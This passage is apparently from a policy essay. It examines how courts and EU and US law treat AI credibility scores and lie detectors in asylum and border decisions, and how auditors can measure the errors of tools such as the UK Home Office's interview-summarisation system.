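The closest European precedent is *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), a Court of Justice of the European Union case about psychological tests, not software. F, a Nigerian man, applied for asylum in Hungary in April 2015, saying he feared persecution because he was gay. The immigration office found no fundamental contradictions in his statements, but it rejected his application that October because of a psychologist's report. The psychologist had used several personality tests, including Rorschach inkblots and "Draw-A-Person-In-The-Rain", and concluded that they could not confirm his sexual orientation.

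The office treated this failure to confirm as a reason to disbelieve him. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tests confirm the claims of 60% of men who truthfully say they are gay and 40% of men who say so falsely. A failure to confirm is then 1.5 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one (a likelihood ratio of 60/40), so it raises a 50% suspicion that a man is lying to only 60%.

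F challenged the refusal. The Hungarian court obtained a report from a forensic institute, which considered the tests appropriate for giving an indication of someone's orientation. The Hungarian court thought it was bound by that report and asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such tests.

The Court of Justice held that authorities may commission expert reports about a claimant's sexual orientation, within limits. A report is suitable only if its methods and principles are sufficiently reliable "in the light of the standards recognised by the international scientific community". The Court did not specify those standards and left national courts to decide whether the tests at issue met them, although France, the Netherlands and the European Commission all strongly disputed that they did.

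Asylum authorities and courts may not base a decision solely on such a report or treat its conclusions as binding. The Court also doubted that claimants can freely consent to the tests, because they know a refusal may count against them.

The Court then ruled out the tests on a different ground, that they intruded on F's private life far more than their possible benefit could justify. Even if they were somewhat reliable, they could give only an approximate indication of his orientation, which was of little use when his statements were consistent. A competent interviewer could help assess his claim without them. It added that an authority doesn't always need to establish a claimant's orientation, since persecutors may target a man because they believe he is gay, even if he isn't.

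### How an AI credibility score would fare

An asylum claimant would be under the same pressure to consent to a lie detector as F was to take the tests. The rule on weight would also apply but might achieve little, because a score can sway people who are free to ignore it, as it did in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. An official could comply with the rule by listing other reasons for a refusal, even if she had looked for them only because of the score.

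The score should fail a test of reliability. Nobody has shown that such a system works on asylum testimony whose truth is known, and researchers do not agree on any reliable sign of lying. However, the outcome would depend on which experts the national court believed. A vendor could cite VeriPol's accuracy of over 90%, which might impress a judge who did not ask who had labelled the reports as true or false.

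The privacy argument is weaker against some AI systems than it was against the inkblot test. The Court called the interference in F's case particularly serious because the tests probed an intimate part of his identity, and it said that a psychologist's report with another purpose would interfere less. A classifier that analyzes an existing interview transcript arguably intrudes even less, though that reasoning does not apply to a camera that measures a claimant's pulse. *F* therefore does not automatically rule out every credibility score.

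The EU has since replaced the asylum directives the Court interpreted. But the ruling also rests on the right to private life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has not changed, so the Court's reasoning should still carry weight.

### What the AI Act bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would classify credibility tools. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *AI Act Update* (2026) that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

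| Use | Treatment under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Giving a border guard a credibility score based on a traveller's face, voice or answers | High-risk |
| Judging whether an asylum claimant's story is plausible | High-risk |
| Inferring a claimant's region of origin from speech, as the German dialect tool does | High-risk |
| Transcribing an interview or summarising it neutrally | Usually exempt from the high-risk rules |
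| Inferring the emotions of workers or students from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ranking migrants by general trustworthiness over time and across settings | May be banned as social scoring |

A border lie detector like the one in the iBorderCtrl project would therefore be high-risk but not banned. The European Commission says that misreading stress or cultural expressions is not in itself a reason to ban a tool. Developers cannot avoid the high-risk category by leaving the final decision to an official, because the official may rely too much on the score. An authority using such a tool must also comply with asylum law and the Charter, so a system could meet every requirement of the Act and still be unlawful under *F*.

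The exemptions depend on a tool's purpose, which is not always a good guide to its effects. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, software can highlight word-for-word differences between two statements without becoming high-risk, unless it labels them as credibility concerns. An official may still see unlabelled differences as credibility concerns. Developers of exempt tools must document why the exemption applies, but they do not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

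The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act classifies it as high-risk wherever it does not ban it. For example, it prohibits employers from using software to infer from a worker's voice that she is nervous. A vendor might argue that its product infers deception without inferring any emotion, and a court may have to decide whether the ban applies.

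The Act's preamble justifies this ban partly by the weak science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an asylum claimant speaking through an interpreter to an official who can refuse her. The evidence for the technology is no better at a border than in an office, though legislators may have thought that border control justified the risk.

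### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The timetable for credibility tools is now:

- The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025, as has the ban on social scoring.
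- Organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it since 2 August 2026, with an exception for some criminal investigations. The law firm COBALT confirms that the postponement did not affect the Act's transparency duties.
- The high-risk rules, including those on accuracy, will apply to polygraph-like tools and asylum tools from 2 December 2027.
- Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, unless someone significantly changes the design before then.

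As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to show that a credibility score is accurate. An asylum office that installed a scoring system in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the accuracy rules applied, although *F* and other laws would still limit what the office could do with it.

### The accuracy evidence the Act will require

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum. Developers must choose their measures and thresholds before testing. They must also check their data for bias and ensure that it is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

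Developers also have to record what they assume their data measure. VeriPol's developers, for example, would have had to record that they treated one officer's labels as the truth. But the Act does not expressly require developers to prove that such an assumption is correct, or that lying changes anything the system can detect. A regulator could object that such labels contain too many errors, but only if it investigated how the officer assigned them.

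Often, nobody outside the company will check the file before the system is used. Among the high-risk uses discussed here, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, which include emotion recognition. Even then, a developer that follows official technical standards may assess its own system. A classifier that reads only asylum transcripts is not biometric, so its developer would assess it alone. Developers must register asylum and border systems in an EU database, but in a section closed to the public, which makes it harder for independent researchers to find errors.

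### American courts and employers

American courts have been ruling on lie detection for more than a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C., rejected a deception test based on blood pressure because scientists had not generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider several factors when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence:

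- whether the theory or technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards controlling its use;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

No single factor is decisive, and the evidence must also fit the question in the case. A text classifier would do well on some of these factors, because researchers can test it and have published many studies of such systems. But an error rate measured on hotel reviews does not establish the error rate on asylum testimony, so a judge who takes the fit requirement seriously should not substitute one for the other.

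*United States v. Scheffer* (1998) concerned an airman who wanted to present a polygraph test he had passed. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded all polygraph evidence, and the main opinion said "there is simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Many state courts also exclude polygraph results, while some admit them if both sides agreed beforehand. New Mexico is unusual in admitting them more freely.

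*Daubert* interprets the Federal Rules of Evidence, which do not bind immigration judges. These judges ask whether evidence is relevant and whether using it would be fundamentally fair. An immigration judge deciding whether to deport someone could therefore consider a credibility score that would be too unreliable for a federal contract trial.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting that workers or job applicants take a lie detector test. It covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge honesty. It probably also covers software that scores a face or voice for deception, but it is less clear whether it covers programs that only analyse text. Some employers, such as security firms and those investigating a specific theft, may use a polygraph under certain conditions. The law does not apply to government employers,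 so it does not stop the Pentagon from testing its own staff.

### Whether legal approval can replace validation

| Scientific question | *F* | EU AI Act, once the rules apply | *Daubert* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the score answer the question being decided? | It must be suitable and necessary | The developer defines its purpose | It must fit the issue |
| Does lying affect what the system measures? | Methods must meet scientific standards | The developer records its assumptions | The judge asks whether anyone has tested the theory |
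| Did the testers know who had lied? | Not specified | Data must be as free of errors as possible | Not specified |
| Is it accurate for people like this claimant? | The national court assesses reliability | Accuracy must be "appropriate" and data representative | The judge considers the error rate |
| How many truthful people may it flag? | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A careful judge or regulator could use any of these rules to demand good evidence, but a less careful one could approve a system without it. The legal scholar Edmond notes that judges with no empirical tests to consider may turn to other, usually weaker, signs of reliability. Alghrani and Bennett argue that the rules in England and Wales are still too permissive and give courts no robust way to check whether expert evidence is reliable.

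If a tribunal admitted an AI credibility score and later tribunals cited its ruling, the score would gain legal authority without any new evidence that it was accurate. The history of forensic science supports this concern. American courts had admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades when a National Research Council committee reported in 2009 that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. Convictions based on these methods were not evidence that the methods worked, because the courts had no independent way of knowing who was guilty.

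A court's ruling against a method does not establish that the method is scientifically invalid. The court in *F* would have ruled the same way even if the tests had been moderately reliable.

Courts can still help by making developers disclose evidence they would otherwise keep confidential. Before admitting a score, a tribunal could ask who labelled the test cases, how they knew who was lying, and how often the system flagged truthful people who spoke through an interpreter. If the developer had never tested the system on such people, the tribunal would have good reason to exclude the score, even if the conformity file was complete.

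## Auditing errors once a system is in use

A tribunal can refuse to admit an untested score, but officials may use the same software in thousands of cases that never reach a tribunal. Someone has to check those cases for errors too, and the worst errors are the hardest to find. An authority that hears of few errors may still be making many. It seldom learns what happened to a refugee who was deported after an official wrongly disbelieved her, and nobody has much reason to reopen a file once an official has accepted an invented claim.

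### Selective labels

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The truth becomes known only for some cases, and the decision itself affects which ones.

Suppose an authority disbelieves 1,000 claimants, and outside evidence later settles the main facts in 60 of their cases. In 24 of the 60, the claimant had told the truth. The error rate in those 60 cases is 40%, but it may not hold for all 1,000, because nobody knows whether the other 940 claimants told the truth. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.4% (24 out of 1,000), if all 940 lied, to 96.4% (964 out of 1,000), if they all told the truth.

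In general, if the truth emerges in a share *s* of cases, and the authority was wrong in a share *e* of those, its overall error rate lies between

*se* and *se* + (1 − *s*).

The gap between these bounds is 1 − *s*, here 94 percentage points. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not narrow it. With 10,000 disbelieved claimants and 600 settled cases, the bounds would be just as far apart.

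An auditor can narrow the range of possible error rates by making an assumption about the cases that were never settled. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases were settled, and the system was wrong in 40% of them. If claimants with good evidence are the ones whose cases get settled, the auditor might assume that the error rate among the other 940 is at most half as high, or 20%. The overall rate would then be at most 21.2%. But officials might instead investigate only the people they suspect of fraud, in which case the settled cases would contain too many liars and the assumption would be wrong.

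Random selection works much better. If the authority had picked 60 of the 1,000 claimants at random, established the truth in every case and found that 24 were truthful, its best estimate would be that 40% of the 1,000 were truthful, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 53%.

### Appeals, second decisions and full reviews

Appeals are the easiest way to find errors because they happen anyway. The UK Home Office reviews some refusals before the appeal hearing and withdraws those it no longer wants to defend. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders (Tuckett, 2026), reports that 74% of the asylum refusals withdrawn this way in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed. The rate for all refusals is presumably much lower, since officials have little reason to withdraw a sound one.

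Appeals reveal almost no cases in which officials wrongly believed an asylum claimant, because people who win asylum have no reason to appeal. They also miss refused claimants who give up or can't find a lawyer. A tribunal may allow an appeal because of new evidence, even when the first official reasoned well from the original file.

Officials can learn from reversed decisions only if they hear about them. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to send appeal outcomes to its decision-making units since it changed its case-management system. A bill now proposes an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, and UNHCR has raised concerns about it (Electronic Immigration Network, *UNHCR publishes detailed observations raising concerns over the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, 2026). If the share of successful appeals changed after such a reform, an auditor could not easily tell whether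 first decisions had changed or only the reviewers.

In a blind re-decision, a second adjudicator decides the same file without seeing the first decision or the software's score. This measures disagreement directly, whereas grant rates give only a range for it. If two adjudicators disagree on 30% of files, and each file has one right answer, their average error rate is at least 15%. It is higher if they both get some of the other files wrong. Because the second adjudicator works from the same file, they can't ask the claimant a question that the first one forgot.

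An authority can find more errors by sending a random sample of claims to a team that has time to interview the claimant again, use another interpreter and look for outside evidence. The sample must include people whom officials believed, and the software's score must not affect who is in it. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

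cases. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is about 456. For an error rate of 20%, it is about 1,540.

These numbers assume that the team settles every case, which it won't. If it reviews 456 cases, finds 18 errors and cannot settle 91, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Doubling the sample would not narrow that range much if a fifth of cases remained unsettled, so the team may do better to spend its time finding evidence to settle them.

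Auditors may want to review a larger share of flagged files than of unflagged ones, but they must then weight the results by each group's share of all files. Suppose a system flags 35% of claim files, and auditors find errors in 60 of 300 flagged files and 15 of 300 unflagged ones. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 12.5%, but the correct estimate is 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 5%, or about 10%.

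### Testing the software directly

Auditors can test software on planted cases, for which they know the right answer. For a tool that summarises interviews, they could write 50 transcripts, put ten important facts in each and count how many of the 500 the summaries omit. Testing a credibility score would require real accounts, perhaps from recognised refugees who agree to another interview and whose imprisonment a prison register confirms. If officials are part of the test, they should not know which files are planted, because they might read those more carefully.

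Planted cases can show that a system makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often it makes that mistake on real claims. Invented transcripts are probably tidier than real ones, in which people go back to correct themselves and interpreters ask them to repeat things.

Language models can also produce different text each time they process the same file, so auditors should run one file many times. If the summary omits a man's second arrest in 8 of 100 runs, whether the official sees it there depends partly on chance. Even if the arrest appears in all 100 summaries, the true omission rate could be as high as 3%. Consistent summaries can still be wrong, because a tool could omit the arrest every time.

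Auditors need to repeat these tests whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt (the instructions that the model receives). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 21 language models on finding credibility assessments in Danish decisions, using 30 combinations of prompts. They found the models imperfect and inconsistent, and warned against relying on a single, arbitrarily chosen model. Summarising an interview is a different task, but there too the results of testing an old model might not apply to a new one.

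To find out whether a system treats groups differently, auditors can change one thing in a file and leave everything else the same. Suppose two interpreters translate the same 200 recorded interviews, and a credibility system scores both versions. It flags 18 people only in the first interpreter's version and six only in the second's. If the interpreters made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Auditors could test wording the same way, for instance by replacing "they beat me" with "I was beaten".

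Changing the nationality in a transcript takes more care because country affects the risk of persecution. A tool that predicts risk should give different answers for a Syrian and a Norwegian, but a tool that summarises what someone said should keep the same facts whichever country appears. A summarising tool that passes this test may still handle real Syrian interviews less well than others, because of place names, dialect or the quality of interpreters.

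### Follow-up and comparisons between groups

Following up with people after their return could reveal the worst false denials. If police arrest a man at the airport for union work that an official didn't believe he had done, the refusal was probably wrong. But the people in most danger are the least likely to answer, because they may be in prison, in hiding or dead. If researchers try to trace 200 returned people, reach 50 and learn that five have suffered persecution, the true share of the 200 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 77.5%, depending on what happened to the other 150.

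The outcome also doesn't show whether the original account was true, since police may arrest a man merely for claiming asylum abroad, even if he lied in his claim. Contact from a foreign government could put someone in danger, so an independent organisation should do this work and agree on a safe method with each person before they leave.

An authority would first need to know where refused claimants are. In June 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised British ministers for not knowing where all refused asylum seekers were in the country, according to Morning Star's *Asylum system is on brink of collapse, MPs warn*. The Home Office told the committee it knew where the "vast majority" were.

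Comparing groups requires much larger samples than estimating one overall rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, auditors need about 430 settled cases in each group, or 4,300 for ten nationalities. Ten groups also form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would appear to differ significantly by chance alone. Auditors should therefore say in advance which comparisons they care about.

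Auditors should compare error rates between groups, not refusal rates or flag rates, which depend partly on how many people in each group are lying. A high flag rate can still justify an investigation. Foxglove, a British non-profit, challenged a Home Office visa algorithm that it said discriminated by nationality, and the Home Office stopped using it in 2020.

### The UK's summarisation and policy-search tools

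The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool is a good test of these methods because its task is narrow and every summary can be compared with a transcript. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions by finding and summarising government notes on conditions in claimants' countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model used in both tools.

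The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which ran between May and December 2024. Officials using the summarisation tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. On average, officials using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than the comparison group.

Technical specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 officials answered a survey, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

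The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, because reviewers had approved a similar share in both groups. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe. The comparison was small, since reviewers checked only a sample of the 429 cases. Even if they had checked them all, wrong decisions would have had to rise from 6% to about 15% for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Specialists had also removed the faulty summaries before officials saw them, whereas officials now use the tool without this check.

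The department acknowledged some of these limits, saying that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups. It recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Open Rights Group asks how the 9% of summaries that were faulty were spread across nationalities and languages. If most of them came from interviews in one language, the average would hide a serious problem for speakers of that language.

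#### What the live checks found

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews went into full use on 27 April 2026. Home Office specialists then checked 203 summaries up to July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, based on freedom of information replies, that 139 passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 without a reported result.

Of the 203 summaries, 45 failed, a rate of 22% with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 28%. If the 19 unexplained summaries had also failed, the rate would be 32%. Both figures apply to the tool's wider use only if specialists chose the summaries at random, and the Home Office's published replies do not show that they did.

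The Home Office also gave 56 of the summaries a second review, and 30 failed that too, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the second review is more reliable, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%. But Illingworth reports that only summaries that had failed or been flagged got a second review. Second reviewers could therefore correct an unfair failure much more easily than catch a faulty summary that had passed.

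Open Rights Group points out that these rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 22%, but the two percentages come from different tests. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it two or below for consistency.

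Specialists also score whether the summary includes the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score for this cannot make a summary fail. A summary could omit a beating and still pass, unless the specialist also decided that the omission made it useless. Officials are least likely to notice omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The live test may be stricter than the pilot's in some ways and more lenient in this one, so the change from 9% to 22% does not show that the tool got worse.

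Open Rights Group's most quoted figure is that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries. This is an estimate, because the Home Office has not said how many summaries the tool produced. It comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000 cases, which is four months of cases at an average of 17,515 a month. Three months would be more realistic, since the tool became fully operational only at the end of April. That gives about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4%, though the tool may have produced fewer summaries than that.

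A random sample of 203 would estimate the failure rate about equally well whether it came from 10,000 summaries or 70,000, so the percentage checked matters little for that estimate. But 203 checks can't protect individual claimants. If the tool did produce 52,500 summaries and 22% were faulty, officials received over 11,000 faulty summaries, and the checks found 45.

A sample of 203 checks is also too small to compare groups. If specialists divided the checks equally between two languages, the smallest difference they would have an 80% chance of detecting would be about 22% against 40%. To compare ten nationalities, they would need to check 4,300 summaries, which would take more than five years at the same pace.

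#### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's main defence is that the summary does not decide claims. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, the minister then responsible, Alex Norris (2026), said officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that regular quality checks cover whether officials considered every document submitted, and that the department was setting up a way for them to report problems with the tool. Ministers have said no independent audit is planned because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

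A faulty summary may do little harm if officials read every transcript carefully. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes the tool saves would otherwise be spent reviewing the transcript. This is good reason for suspicion but not proof, since an official who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping any of it. Officials in the pilot told interviewers that the summary had not influenced their decisions, but people don't always know what has influenced them.

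The department could use a planted-error test to measure how often officials miss omissions in the summaries. It would give them closed files with summaries, some of which leave out an important fact that is in the transcript, and count how often that fact is missing from their written reasons. The existing quality checks cannot measure this because they examine whether the official considered the evidence, not whether the summary was right. The reporting inbox received only seven reports in four months, but that doesn't show that errors are rare, because an official who relies on a summary won't notice what it leaves out.

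The policy-search tool has even less monitoring. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped. One mistake in this tool could affect many people; if its answers wrongly stated that police in a certain country protect women from violent husbands, several claimants might lose for the same reason. A random sample of cases could miss such an error, so auditors should also sample the questions officials ask and compare the answers with the country notes. They may be able to do this for past cases, because ministers said in an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* that the department logs every question and can audit it.

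### Errors of summary, procedure and truth

An authority can make three kinds of error about one claimant. Suppose a union organiser says that police beat him after a strike and later came looking for him. If the tool's summary omits the later visits, that is an error of summary, which anyone with the transcript can find. If the official sees two conflicting dates and never asks him about them, that is an error of procedure, which a reviewer can find in the file. If she decides that police never beat him when they did, that is an error of truth, which a reviewer can find only with evidence from outside the file.

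Any of these errors can occur without the others. An official may read the transcript and ignore a bad summary. She may also follow every rule and still disbelieve a truthful man, or ask him poor questions and still believe him.

The published British figures cover the first two kinds:

| Check | Result | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries in the 2024 pilot | 9% removed | Summary |
| Summaries in live use, April to July 2026 | 45 of 203 failed | Summary |
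| Routine reviews of decisions, November 2024 to October 2025 | 186 of 3,040 "unsatisfactory and wrong" | Mainly procedure |
| Grants reviewed in August and September 2025 | 37 of 47 had insufficient evidence | Procedure |

The last two rows come from Tuckett. Most or all of the decisions predate the live summarisation tool, so they don't measure its effect. In 186 decisions, 6% of those sampled, reviewers thought the outcome was probably wrong or found a serious failing in areas such as safeguarding. The sample is large, so the confidence interval is narrow, at about 5% to 7%. But the rate leaves out mistakes that reviewers missed, such as when a reviewer shares an official's false belief about how refugees behave.

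The technical specialists who do these reviews were not always reliable either. Senior caseworkers checked the specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38% satisfactory.

Reviewers thought the 37 grants were likely to be incorrect because the officials had too little evidence to decide. Some of the recipients may still be refugees whose interviewers asked too few questions. Tuckett found that officials under time pressure had asked claimants to limit their answers. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would lack any facts the claimant left out.

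Relabelling can also hide errors. The Home Office told inspectors it planned to report some decisions it had classed as unsatisfactory as "correct decisions with errors". This category would include decisions with errors serious enough to fail the review, as long as the reviewer thought the outcome was probably right. The department could then report more correct decisions without any change in how officials decide claims.

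### The records an auditor needs

Most of these audits are impossible unless the authority starts keeping the right records before anyone suspects a problem. For each claim, an auditor needs:

- the interview recording, the transcript, and the names of the language and interpreter;
- the exact summary, answer or score that the official saw, and when she saw it;
- the version of the model and the full prompt;
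- the official's view before she saw the output, if the authority asked for one;
- the final decision, with a finding on each important fact;
- any appeal, withdrawal or later evidence, linked to the original file;
- whether an auditor selected the case at random or because someone had complained.

Several of these are missing or secret in the UK. The Home Office has refused to release the summarisation prompt, so Illingworth had to reconstruct one and run it 100 times. A reconstruction can show how such a tool might behave, but it does not test the one that officials use. The pilot version also gave no references to the transcript, so each summary takes longer to check.

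Even basic counts can be unreliable. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the quality standard over 12 months, but the Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. The inspectors also found that some officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Logs of the approved tools would not show this, so auditors should also survey officials anonymously about which other tools they use.

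The authority has to hold the full file because it decides the claim. It should not leave the only copy of the prompts or logs with the company that built the tool, which may change the model or lose the contract. An independent inspector should be able to pick cases at random, see everything in them and publish the results without the authority's approval. In Britain, the chief inspector of borders already has a legal duty to monitor how the Home Office makes asylum decisions, though the Home Secretary can remove material from reports for national security or safety reasons. Open Rights Group has asked for an inspection of both tools. Tuckett's last inspection of asylum casework came too early to assess them, since only 6 of the 252 officials who answered its survey question had used the summarisation tool.

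A central archive of refugees' testimony would be dangerous if a persecuting government obtained it. Auditors can reduce the risk by working with files without names, while a separate office holds the key that links each file to a person. But they can't remove every identifying detail, because changing the place or date of an arrest might hide the error they are looking for.

Claimants should receive the summary too, since they know best what they said. At present the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI, and they can ask it to correct the interview record but cannot see the summary. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which Open Rights Group commissioned from lawyers, warns that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law. Some claimants might try to improve their story, but an official could check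 each proposed correction against the recording. A man whose summary left out the second police visit could point to the minute at which he described it.
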